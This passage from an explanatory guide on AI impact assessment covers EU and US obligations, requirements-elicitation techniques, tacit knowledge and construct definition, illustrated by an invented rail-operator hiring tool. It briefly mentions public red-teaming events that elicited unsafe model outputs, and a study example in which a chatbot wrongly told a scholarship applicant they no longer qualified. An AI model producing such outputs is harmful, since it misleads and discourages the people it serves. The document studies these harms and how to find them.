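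American federal agencies have firmer obligations under Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, and feedback from end users and the public. The memorandum does not bind a private employer or a state railway.

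| Document | Who must follow it | Must affected people be consulted? | Must a measurable criterion result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers in the EU, from 2 December 2027 | No, though a recital suggests it | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | No | No |
| NIST framework | Nobody | No, but it recommends consultation | No, but it recommends metrics for the main risks |
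| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Feedback from end users and the public is a minimum practice | Testing is compulsory, but the agency chooses the measures |

A rail operator in the EU could therefore probably meet Article 27 without consulting the people affected. It might list women, older applicants and disabled applicants as the groups affected, name indirect discrimination as the risk, describe its complaints procedure and submit the form. The list would still omit the foreign-trained controllers, so the fairness test would not cover them.

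## Ways of drawing out harms, and how well they work

An operator that consults foreign-trained controllers still has to decide how to question them. If an interviewer asks whether they have any concerns about AI, they may talk about privacy or job losses and never mention the employer that the tool failed to recognise. Elicitation means drawing concerns and needs out of people, documents and observed practice, and the method affects which harms are identified. Researchers have run experiments on elicitation techniques since the 1980s. More recently, AI researchers have added methods, some of which use a language model for part of the work.

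### The usual techniques

Most of the techniques are easy to describe. The right-hand column gives invented results for the rail operator.

| Technique | What the interviewer does | What it might yield |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | Lets the person lead the conversation | A worry that was on nobody's list |
| Structured interview | Puts prepared questions to everyone | Answers the evaluator can compare across recruiters |
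| Laddering | Keeps asking why something matters or what it consists of, and arranges the answers as a tree | A chain from rework to late interviews to unfilled posts |
| Card sorting | Has the person sort cards, such as old applications, into piles and explain the piles | Distinctions that recruiters make and the job profile omits |
| Protocol analysis | Has the person think aloud while doing the task | The point at which a recruiter stops reading |
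| Scaling | Has the person rate or compare items | An order of importance among known worries |
| Workshop | Brings several people together to discuss or design something | A disagreement between recruiters and applicants |
| Scenario or vignette | Describes a short fictional situation and asks what could go wrong | Harms from a tool that nobody uses yet |

Large projects combine several of these methods. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, 2026) describes a European project on an AI tool that predicts how breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy. The project consulted 148 people: 23 health professionals answered a survey, 16 patients and carers joined focus groups, 103 people attended workshops and six gave in-depth interviews. It drew 184 requirements from these consultations, the funding contract, and legal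 and ethical research. Dantas warns that differences in authority and technical knowledge may have given some participants more weight. In the workshops, health professionals and AI developers outnumbered patients and carers by 56 to 23.

Somebody has to try different techniques on similar people and compare the results to find out which sessions were worth the effort, because a total of 184 doesn't show that.

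### What the experiments found

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed 30 such studies covering 43 techniques. Interviews, especially structured ones, were among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Neither the analyst's experience nor the use of diagrams or other intermediate models during the session appeared to matter.

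Two years later, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos searched again for 27 publications that the first review had been unable to obtain (*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*). They found 13 of the publications, nine of which contained usable material, covering 13 studies. The new results supported the old ranking. Interviews were easier to apply than laddering or scaling, and more efficient than scaling. Laddering gathered fuller information than card sorting and came second overall. Dieste and Juristo published a fuller version of the review in 2011. *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, by Carrizo, Dieste and López, cites that version for the finding that structured interviews generally work better than unstructured ones.

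Each of these findings rests on very few studies. Two experiments, one published in a marketing journal and the other in a journal of wood science, found that interviews are easier than laddering. Two experiments on extracting knowledge from experts found that laddering gathers more than sorting, but another found no difference. Dieste and colleagues noticed that in that experiment, unlike in most of the others, the people questioned had little experience of the subject. If that explains the result, the choice of technique may matter less with first-time applicants than with experienced recruiters.

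The finding on analysts' experience is also unsettled. Carrizo and colleagues examined five interview experiments for factors that might have changed the results, including the interviewer's experience. They had only four earlier experiments comparing structured with unstructured interviews, so they began running their own with computing students to add more. Evidence is also short well beyond interviews. *Contextual attributes impacting the effectiveness of requirements elicitation Techniques* (2017) reports that experiments had confirmed only a third of the circumstances that theorists expected to affect how well a technique works.

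### Why nobody could average the results

The usual way to combine experiments is meta-analysis, which calculates an average effect and gives more weight to precise studies. Dieste and colleagues explain that it requires at least two replications of the same experiment, and the number of participants, mean and variance for each group. Software researchers seldom repeat an experiment exactly, and many don't publish the variances or even the means.

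The reviewers therefore used something close to vote counting. For each claim, they counted the studies that supported it, opposed it or found no difference. They also had to decide which techniques were similar enough to count together. For example, one marketing experiment compared "free elicitation" with "hierarchical dichotomization". The reviewers treated the first as an interview and the second as laddering, because hierarchical dichotomization differs from laddering only in splitting every branch in two. This is reasonable, but another team might not have grouped the techniques this way.

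Vote counting can show that studies with different designs point in the same direction, but not how much better one technique is, and it is unreliable when experiments are small. Suppose structured interviews really are better, and each small experiment has a 40% chance of detecting this (an invented figure). With three experiments, the chance that most of them detect it is 35%. With 30, it falls to about 10%, so gathering more small studies makes the wrong answer more likely.

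For this reason, the findings of "no difference" are the least trustworthy, including the one about experienced analysts. The 2008 update also contradicts itself on whether interviews and laddering sessions take equally long. Its results list that claim as refuted, because two studies had found a difference and two had not, but its discussion cites the claim as evidence that they do.

A structured interview is still a sensible default for an evaluator with time for only one technique, since it did well in the comparisons and needs little equipment or training. But the reviews judged techniques by measures such as the amount of information, its completeness and the time taken. An evaluator looking for harms may care more about a harm that only one stakeholder mentions, and a technique that draws out a lot of information on average could miss it.

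### Showing people examples

Interviews work less well when people have never used the system. One remedy is to show them what it does and ask what is wrong with it. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) did this for chatbots with 44 people in the United States from four historically marginalised groups: women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people.

Experts first listed themes of hateful or demeaning speech about each group. A language model then played both a hostile user and a chatbot, producing hundreds of conversations on each theme. The researchers picked six to ten borderline conversations for each session, because obviously harmless or very offensive ones give people less to discuss. Participants rated each reply privately, discussed it in a 90-minute focus group and rated it again. Two researchers turned participants' objections and suggestions into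 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot said they would probably qualify, but when the user mentioned having worked as a software engineer for five years, it said they didn't because they were no longer "underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and could discourage someone from further study. They wanted it to say that it couldn't judge the case and refer the user to someone who could.

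The eight focus groups produced 38 rules, which Bergman and colleagues compared with the rules that developers had written for three language models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the classified rules from the focus groups, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Preventing harmful content accounted for between 31% and 73% of each developer's rules, compared with 11% of the focus groups'. Claude's and Llama 2's rules also mentioned human rights, and Claude's mentioned long-term dangers from AI, neither of which the participants raised.

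It is hard to know why the lists differ. The participants may have wanted impartiality because of their experience as members of these groups, or because they had just read a series of slanted answers. A comparison group, such as software developers who read the same conversations, would have helped separate the two explanations. *CALMA* (2025) also points out that the researchers had selected the dialogues and set the themes beforehand. Bergman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking the first focus group from each community what was missing and using the answers to choose conversations for the second.

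A rule such as "do not assume the user's preferences" needs more work to become a metric. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) comes closer to producing metrics with Samiksha, a method for evaluating health chatbots in which community members and specialists jointly create the evaluation categories and judgements.

### Making people imagine a mistake

There may be no examples to show before a tool is running, so AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI") uses invented ones. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tried it on five uses of AI, including hiring.

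The method starts with a grid. The rows are stakeholders, such as the applicant, the hiring manager and the applicant's family. The columns are ways the system can go wrong. It may reject a qualified person or accept an unqualified one, once or repeatedly, in an ordinary case or an outrageous one. Each cell becomes a vignette in which the reader imagines being that stakeholder, and it ends with the unfinished sentence "you may be harmed because...". Crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) and GPT-3, an early language model, both completed the sentences.

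The 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 answers, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. For hiring, the type of error affected the kinds of harm that came up, so the rail operator has good reason to ask about both a capable applicant ranked too low by the tool and an unsuitable one ranked too high. Repeated errors brought out much the same harms as single ones, possibly because the two versions of the vignette differed by only a few words.

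Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether teams should start from such a list or use it only to check their own. Some also noted that teams would have to read through thousands of harms instead of thinking of them.

The crowd workers were also mostly imagining experiences they hadn't had. Of those who answered a question about it, only about 15% believed that an AI system had ever affected them badly.

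In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) applied a similar grid to hiring and medical diagnosis. They gave vignettes to 251 students and to GPT-4, and asked them to choose up to two harms from a list. For applicants, answers converged on lost opportunities. The fixed list makes answers easy to count, but respondents can't report a harm that isn't on it. The researchers had also cut the stakeholders for hiring to four: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company. Recruiters had no row. With a similar omission, the rail operator would have learned nothing about frontline staff taking the blame.

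### Letting the public test the system

People can also look for harms by red-teaming, a term from computer security for attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large hacking conference, red-teamed language models from several companies at a public event. A competition called Adversarial Nibbler collected prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. In February 2024, a community event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, combined attacks on AI systems with discussion of how Black residents might use them.

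A successful red-teaming attack gives the evaluator a specific input and a specific bad output, which most interviews don't. It gives little information about how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, because participants are trying to make the system fail. Someone still has to find out what the output would do to a person. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites a review which found that confidentiality agreements generally hide red-teaming practices.

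The rail operator could run a small version with controllers who trained abroad. The controllers would write realistic applications, change only the employer's name and see whether the ranking moved. If an applicant drops 60 places (an invented figure) when a Polish railway replaces a domestic one, people can see the problem without statistical training.

People who know the circumstances may think of harms that ordinary accuracy scores can hide. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, held three workshops about SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital within a year. They chose 12 members of the public from 96 volunteers, giving priority to marginalised groups. Of seven harms, the participants put one clearly first: patients with few resources could get inaccurate scores,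 and so late diagnoses, because the health service holds too little data about them. The model's data do not include income or employment, so nobody could check this by splitting the existing accuracy figures by either. The workshops identified a missing measurement but did not establish that the harm occurs.

Participants found it much harder to design that measurement. One proposal compared average scores for poorer and better-off patients. Equal averages would be the wrong target if poorer patients face more emergencies, since the model would then have to underestimate their risk. Comparing predictions with actual admissions in each group would come closer to measuring the original worry. Lay participants can therefore contribute a great deal to the list of harms without inventing the metrics, although they should have a chance to object to the metrics chosen.

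### Language models as interviewers and readers

The rail operator's 40 interviews in the earlier example took 200 hours. A chatbot that could conduct them would remove the main practical objection to asking more people.

*LLMREI* (2025) reports that an interviewing chatbot drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many common mistakes as a human interviewer. Calculating that percentage requires a complete list of requirements, which a researcher can prepare for an experiment but nobody has for a new deployment. The researchers still want people to conduct sensitive or complex interviews, which would probably include one with somebody who has just lost a job opportunity.

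Other work suggests where the missing quarter might be. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that models that chat freely tend to ask generic questions early on and struggle to uncover needs that people leave implicit. Its remedy is to give the model structured knowledge of how good interviews go. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes two studies in which participants opened a link and spoke to an AI interviewer whenever it suited them. According to the paper, it is still untested whether the answers are as rich as those a human interviewer would get, and whether the transcripts are faithful.

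A more modest use of language models is to help people word what they mean. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) proposes that a model rewrite a person's need as a short, standard statement, which the person then checks. The check is essential because a fluent rewrite could change the meaning, for example by turning "nobody reads them any more" into a request for faster processing.

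Models can also search for harms that people have already described. *RiskLens* (2026) reviews several such tools, including BLIP, which extracts and sorts undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and Farsight, which finds incident reports related to the application a developer is building. Neither can find harms that nobody has published. Train controllers who gave up on an application form, for example, may not have posted about it anywhere. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) analyses Reddit comments and acknowledges that the choice of site affects whose harms become visible. Forums in other languages would reveal different harms.

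Summaries can also omit harms. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues showing that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. If one applicant in 40 mentions foreign experience, a summary of "the main themes" could easily leave it out. An evaluator should ask the model to list every distinct harm, with the passage that supports it, and read at least some of the transcripts to see what the model missed.

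### Language models as stand-ins

Some researchers have a model play the stakeholder. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) compares invited people with a simulated stakeholder as practice interviewees for students. The simulation stayed on topic and recorded everything. The real people took longer than planned, and their requirements grew as students asked more questions. An evaluator wants questions to draw out new requirements, though this is inconvenient for a teacher who wants consistent results. The students tended to prefer the real people, and many suggested using the simulation to prepare for real interviews.

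Rehearsal seems the right use for a simulated applicant. An evaluator can test questions on one to see whether they are confusing, or get ideas for topics to raise. But it has no job to lose and cannot consent to a threshold, so consulting it doesn't satisfy the normative reason for asking people. It may also give a plausible answer about foreign applicants that isn't based on any information about the ones this operator turned down.

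### What people and models each miss

Buçinca and colleagues compared the harms listed by the crowd with those listed by GPT-3. Across the five uses, the crowd gave more examples of legal and reputational harm and of demeaning portrayals of groups. GPT-3 gave more examples of lost resources or opportunities, poor service and damage to well-being. The difference was weakest for hiring, where it could have been due to chance.

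Neither the crowd's list of harms nor GPT-3's was clearly longer. For hiring, the crowd's answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two together covered 13.6. People often cite this increase as the reason to use both. However, the combined list drew on twice as many answers, so some of the increase could come from collecting more answers. A fairer test would compare the combined list with one from a crowd twice the size.

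Govers and colleagues studied teams rather than individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed the effects of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating kidneys. Half the teams could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

| | Risks listed with AI | Risks listed without AI | Average severity with and without AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 96 | 80 | 3.56 and 3.30 |
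| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 | 3.51 and 3.53 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI listed more risks, and raters judged them more plausible and severe. For the kidney system, there was little difference in number or severity, although raters thought the risks from teams with AI were more specific to that use. The risks people came up with themselves were more often about whole systems and long periods, while the AI's were mostly about ways the model could fail. For a hiring tool, for example, an AI might suggest that the tool will misread an unusual CV, while a recruiter might suggest that in five years nobody will remember how to judge one.

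The experiment included only three chatbot teams and two kidney teams in each condition, so one talkative group could account for much of the difference in numbers. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, which doesn't qualify them to judge risks in kidney allocation. The participants came from universities and companies, so the experiment did not compare AI with patients. GPT-3 and GPT-4.1 are both well behind current models. A newer model might close some of the gaps, but it would still lack unrecorded facts about the operator's recruiters and applicants.

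Workshop participants preferred to develop their own ideas first and turn to the AI when they were stuck, and one said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". An evaluator could therefore ask people to list harms unaided, then show them the model's list and ask which items are real in their workplace. The evaluator should treat anything the model adds as a question to investigate until someone can connect it to the deployment.

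### From a general worry to a particular afternoon

The following interview is with a recruiter at the rail operator who has used the tool during a trial. All the answers are invented. The interview is structured, meaning that the interviewer asks every recruiter the same main questions, and it includes some laddering.

1. "What worries you about the ranking tool?" The recruiter answers that people will stop thinking. The interviewer writes this down in the recruiter's words and doesn't yet suggest a term such as over-reliance.
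2. "When did you last see that happen, or nearly happen?" The recruiter remembers a controller with 12 years' experience abroad whom the tool had placed 140th out of 160. If nothing comes to mind, the interviewer asks about the last application the recruiter handled.
3. "Take me through it from when you opened the list." It turns out that the recruiter had read the chatbot's summary of the top 30 applicants and opened no applications below them. A colleague happened to recognise the controller's name.
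4. "What could have told you earlier that something was wrong?" The summary said "no relevant employer", and the application listed a national railway. This mismatch is a possible indicator.
5. "What would have happened if your colleague had said nothing?" The controller would have missed the interview, and the post might have stayed empty until the autumn. The recruiter adds that a manager would have asked who signed off the list.
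6. "Why does that last part matter to you?" The recruiter had 90 minutes for 160 applications and thinks it unfair to take the blame. What began as a worry about thinking now includes one about liability.
7. "Can you remember a time when the tool was right and you would have been wrong?" The recruiter describes a strong applicant whose poor spelling would have put them off. Without this question, the interviews would collect only complaints, and the operator might remove something useful.
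8. "Who would tell this story differently?" The recruiter names the manager who set the 90-minute limit. The interviewer also needs to contact the controller, who may not know that any of this happened.

The interviewer then asks to sit beside the recruiter during the next batch of applications, because people describing their work can leave out the parts they no longer notice.

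## Needs that people do not or cannot state

Sitting beside a recruiter takes time, so an evaluator needs some idea of what it could reveal that an interview would not. To work this out, requirements researchers consider what the stakeholder and the analyst (the person asking the questions) each know. They took their labels from Donald Rumsfeld, who as US Secretary of Defense spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns at a 2002 press briefing. They added the combination he left out, the unknown known.

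Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, used these four classes to review elicitation techniques. The rail examples here are invented.

| Class | The stakeholder | The evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Knows it and has said so | Knows it | Recruiters may override a ranking |
| Known unknown | May know it | Knows that it is missing | How often recruiters override one |
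| Unknown known | Knows it but has not passed it on | Does not suspect that it exists | Recruiters keep a private list of good applicants from earlier rounds |
| Unknown unknown | Does not know it | Does not know it | The tool misjudges foreign railway experience, and nobody has noticed |

Unknown knowns are also called tacit knowledge. Some writers use that term only for skills that people cannot put into words, but in requirements engineering it covers anything a person knows but does not pass on, whatever the reason.

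### Four reasons for silence

Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018), in *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, mention several reasons why experts don't reveal what they know. With one addition, that people may not realise they know something, the list looks like this for the rail operator:

- **They withhold it on purpose.** A recruiter who is behind schedule approves the top 20 applicants unread, which the rules forbid.
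- **They don't see its value.** Some applicants apply by phone and a clerk fills in the form, so the tool scores the clerk's wording. The clerk assumes that an evaluator of AI would not care.
- **They can't express it.** An experienced controller can tell which trainees will stay calm when a signal fails, but can't explain how.
- **They don't know they have it.** A recruiter slows down at applications from small depots, where staff learn several jobs, and would sincerely deny treating them differently.

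A better question may be enough to get the clerk's information. It probably won't help the controller, and the recruiter who breaks the rules has good reason not to answer it.

### What a misunderstanding can reveal

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, studied how hidden knowledge comes out in conversation. They simulated 34 unstructured interviews in which customers described software they wanted built. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as art history, medicine and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview, recorded the conversations and noted 232 fragments that seemed ambiguous.

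An ambiguity, in their definition, occurs when the analyst takes a different meaning from a remark than the customer intended, or can't find any meaning in it. For a piece of information *k*, they write:

accessible(*k*) = interpretable(*k*) ∧ acceptable(*k*)

The analyst has to make sense of the customer's words, and that interpretation has to fit what the analyst already believes about the customer's goals, requirements and field. Either step can fail, and the analyst can also settle on a wrong meaning.

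| Type of ambiguity | What happens | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation unclarity | The analyst can't make sense of the words | An art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method" |
| Acceptance unclarity | The words make sense but don't fit | A customer who wanted to know when a bus would arrive also asked for its position |
| Multiple understanding | Two or more meanings seem possible | "Areas" could be places or topics |
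| Detected incorrect disambiguation | The analyst chooses a wrong meaning and notices that it doesn't fit | Players would "create" a game character, meaning that their exercise would shape it |
| Undetected incorrect disambiguation | The analyst chooses a wrong meaning that seems to fit | A baby swing should vary its movement, by which the customer meant direction and the analyst understood frequency |

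The bus example shows how an analyst's confusion can reveal tacit knowledge. The analyst couldn't see why anyone would need the bus's position as well as the waiting time, so he or she asked. The customer wanted to know whether traffic was holding up the bus, so they could choose another means of transport. The customer had never mentioned this goal, and the analyst would not have known to ask about it if the request had made sense at first.

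Ferrari and colleagues judged that 96% of the ambiguous fragments from experts and 91% of those from software engineers led to something the customer had not stated or neither person had known. Most of what the experts' fragments revealed was about their field. These figures are weak evidence of how much tacit knowledge an ordinary interview would reveal, because the analyst specialised in ambiguity, the researchers classified their own interviews, and nobody could count what stayed hidden. The researchers also advise against drawing general conclusions from the numbers.

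They also note that this route fails when a wrong meaning seems to fit, because the analyst has no reason to ask. They found such errors only when a later remark happened to expose them, as when the customer with the baby swing described "three in this direction, two in this direction".

Suppose a recruiter says they "always check borderline applicants". The recruiter means applicants a manager has asked about, but the evaluator thinks of those ranked near the interview cutoff and could build a whole test around the wrong group. Asking the recruiter to point out three borderline applicants in the last batch would probably expose the mistake. It also helps for evaluators to admit when they don't understand a term, because pretending to understand in order to seem competent loses them a chance to learn.

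### Following ship surveyors to work

Some knowledge never comes up in conversation. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) describes an example at DNV, whose surveyors inspect ships and issue the certificates that ships need to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software that about 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record faults. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested new features with them by video call every two or three months. The developers had never had such close contact with users, but they still felt that they didn't understand the surveyors' work and asked to visit a ship.

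Sporsem and colleagues interviewed nine people, including developers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours with surveyors on the job. They found several things that the workshop and interviews had missed:

- Surveyors were supposed to enter faults in an application during the inspection. Their breaks were short and unpredictable and the menus took too many taps, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand.
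- DNV had added a chat function to capture how surveyors solve problems. They used it for simple questions and phoned colleagues about difficult ones, so DNV never captured the most useful conversations.
- Surveyors depend on the captain and crew to open hatches and stop maintenance work. They build this cooperation over coffee, often with drawings and checklists on the surveyor's screen. The developers didn't know that their software played a part in these meetings, and the surveyors thought it irrelevant to them.
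- Within minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive surroundings, and went on to find numerous faults. Surveyors notice signs such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew. This one attributed the decision to experience and a "gut feeling".

The surveyors simplified and generalised in interviews, but on board they could point to the situation in front of them and explain it in more detail.

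The comparison was not controlled. The observers spent far more time with surveyors than an interviewer normally would, which may explain some of the difference. DNV also helped fund the research, and the report does not establish whether the findings improved the software. The classification is also less clear in practice. Sporsem and colleagues list surveyors' avoidance of the application among the things unknown to both sides, although the surveyors presumably knew they were writing notes by hand.

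Sending developers into the field required travel and protective equipment and took time away from development. Sporsem and colleagues don't total the costs. They argue that sending developers into the field for even a week may well be worth it. This is plausible, particularly for a system with 1,000 users, but they did not measure the savings.

The rail operator could do it in less time because its recruiters work in offices. Spending one eight-hour day with each of four recruiters would take 32 hours (invented figures), compared with 200 hours for the interviews in the earlier example. Recruiters may read more carefully when somebody is watching, so the evaluator should also check the system's records of which applications they open on other days.

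### Matching the remedy to the reason

The following remedies are reasonable choices, but nobody has tested them against one another for finding harms from AI.

| Why the need stays hidden | What to try | At the rail operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person withholds it | An anonymous channel, and a comparison of accounts from different roles | Ask how many applications recruiters open, and report only the total | In a small team, a manager may guess who answered |
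| The person doesn't see its value | Questions about workarounds | Ask what people still do by phone, on paper or in their own spreadsheets | The evaluator may ask about the wrong part of the work |
| The person can't express it | Observation, or a prototype that provokes objections | Show controllers a crude profile of the ideal applicant | People may reject it without being able to say what is missing |
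| The person doesn't know they have it | Observation, with questions about particular actions | Ask why a recruiter slowed down at one application | The recruiter may make up a reason afterwards |

Comparing accounts can reveal a workaround without anyone having to confess. Suppose a manager says that recruiters read every application in full. The recruiter in the earlier interview had 90 minutes for 160 applications, or about 34 seconds each. The manager may believe the claim, but the two accounts can't both be right. The evaluator can then ask recruiters how they cope with the time limit, which is easier to answer than whether they break the rules.

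The evidence that anonymity helps people speak openly is weaker than one might expect. In the Delphi method, experts answer a question, see one another's anonymised answers and revise their own. Sutcliffe and colleagues adapted it for dementia specialists, using workshops followed by a questionnaire that let people reflect away from the group. But the specialists had no obvious reason to hide anything, so their experience is weak evidence of how anonymity would affect recruiters who fear for their jobs. An evaluator who can't protect recruiters should tell them so before asking them questions.

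Sutcliffe and colleagues also recommend giving experts a "straw man", a rough proposal to react against. For example, the evaluator might propose that a good controller has five years' experience and no gaps in employment, and let working controllers criticize it. Similarly, a participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) said that people "know a bad output when they see it", and the paper reports that looking at outputs helped developers refine their criteria for judging a language model.

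*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people who revise their criteria in this way have changed their minds or are only responding to quirks of the outputs they saw. An evaluator can check by trying the new criteria on fresh examples. Sutcliffe and Sawyer rated both prototypes and workshops as having limited potential for finding unknown knowns. They expected more from open-ended questions and observation, although they thought that discoveries through observation depended partly on luck. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not experimental results.

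### Where no technique is reliable

Sutcliffe and colleagues found that card sorting, the Delphi method and the other standard techniques for questioning experts are not guaranteed to uncover knowledge that people can't express. A skilled observer can notice when someone acts on such knowledge and ask about it, but the person may still answer "gut feeling". The evaluator would then know that the skill exists and matters without being able to define it.

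Unknown unknowns are harder still, because there may be nobody to ask. Sutcliffe and colleagues met this problem while designing software to detect early signs of dementia from changes in how people use a computer. The specialists could suggest warning signs, such as repeatedly opening the same wrong document, but they couldn't say how much computer use varies among healthy people, since there had been few long-term studies of it. This information turned out to be critical for telling illness from ordinary variation, so the team had to record volunteers' activity to get it.

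Having a language model conduct the interviews doesn't remove these limits. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 website projects. The best model uncovered 32% of the needs the client left out of the initial request, and none uncovered more than about 1% of those about visual style. Newer models may do better, but the simulated client worked from a written list of needs, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find knowledge people cannot express.

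Holmes and colleagues therefore treat automated document searches as a complement to talking with people. A policy document may contain the official hiring procedure but is unlikely to include the fact that nobody has time to follow it.

### Metrics that leave out the obvious

Metrics built only from the concerns people state will omit what everyone in the setting takes for granted. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing managers at a large American hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they assessed five AI tools for medical images. All five tools came with reports of high accuracy but disappointed in the hospital's own trials.

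When the managers looked for an explanation, they learned that the "correct" answers used to judge a breast cancer tool came from radiologists who had not looked at each patient's earlier images. The developers had arranged this so that people and software would work from the same information. But comparing new images with old ones is so basic that radiologists regard skipping it as malpractice. The accuracy score therefore measured how often the tool agreed with answers produced in a way the hospital would never have accepted from its own staff.

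This omission can't explain all the disappointing results. The hospital's trials also largely treated radiologists' opinions as the correct answers, and radiologists often disagree. Still, the managers discovered the omission only after they had begun to question the scores, even though they compared old and new images as part of their profession.

The rail operator could make a similar mistake with disruption management, the work of keeping trains running when a signal fails or something blocks the line. Everyone in a control room knows how much this matters, so a controller may not think to mention it when asked about a hiring tool. Holmes and colleagues' sample brief does flag that the selection criteria may not match disruption management skills. Suppose an expert panel ranks applications by qualifications and years of service, and the tool agrees with the panel 90% of the time. If neither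 the panel nor the tool considers how applicants handle disruption, the tool can score well and still recommend the wrong people.

Training a model on past data doesn't necessarily remove the need for experts' knowledge either. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) spent two years following the development of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers initially wanted to keep hiring experts out of the process, but ended up alternating between excluding and including their knowledge.

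Before settling on a metric, the operator's evaluator could write an imaginary shortlist that meets every stated criterion and ask controllers what is wrong with it. If they object that nobody on it has dealt with a major disruption, the evaluator has found a construct that the interviews missed.

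## Defining the construct before choosing a metric

"Handling disruption" has not yet been defined. It could mean knowing the procedure when a signal fails, staying calm, or getting trains moving again quickly, and an applicant may be good at one of these and poor at another. If the rail operator's evaluator picks a test before choosing a meaning, the test will determine the meaning without anyone having discussed it.

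Developers of AI tests often don't clearly define what their tests measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 48% of those definitions were of concepts with competing meanings or no clear one, such as "harmlessness". So about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

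Deciding whether a definition is open to dispute takes judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the review's questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it can't show how often employers define what they test. A disputed definition isn't necessarily bad. Nobody could define harmlessness in a way that everyone accepts, but developers can still say which meaning they chose. If they give no definition, readers can't tell what the score measures.

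### Four levels between an idea and a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper, sets out the four levels usually used to describe the steps, with democracy as its main example. The wording of the entries below is illustrative, and the last score is invented.

| Level | What it contains | Democracy | Over-reliance at the rail operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the idea | Free elections, civil rights, social equality | Blind trust, lost skills, skipped reading |
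| Systematized concept | The meaning chosen for this purpose, with an explicit definition | Government chosen in free elections | Leaving a wrong ranking in place that the recruiter could have corrected |
| Indicators | The signs to look for and the procedure for scoring them | Whether a ruling party that loses an election gives up power | Whether the recruiter moves a misplaced applicant |
| Scores | The result for each case | Mexico before 2000 gets 5 out of 10 | A recruiter leaves 12 of 40 errors uncorrected |

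The levels help people work out what they disagree about. Someone who objects to Mexico's score of 5 may think the indicator measured the freedom of its elections inaccurately, which better data could settle. Or they may think democracy also requires social equality, an objection that no data on elections can answer. Adcock and Collier count only the first dispute as one about validity, because scores can be checked against a definition but not against all the meanings people attach to a concept. They want people to argue about the definition too, but separately.

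Researchers can also revise a definition after seeing the scores it produces. In parts of Central and South America, elections were fairly free but the armed forces kept control of some areas of policy. These countries scored high under definitions of democracy that covered only elections, which seemed wrong, so some scholars added that an elected government must have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call such a change a "friendly amendment", because it captures the original idea better without replacing it. The rail operator might need a similar amendment if its recruiters are officially allowed to override rankings but in practice need a manager's permission.

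The same definition can also need different indicators in different places. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation in five countries. The researchers counted party membership in four of them, but counted work in election campaigns in the United States, where party membership has a different form and meaning. The rail operator hires across 20 regions. If recruiters in one region record overrides in the system and recruiters in another call the hiring manager instead, a count of recorded overrides would wrongly suggest that recruiters in the second region never question the tool.

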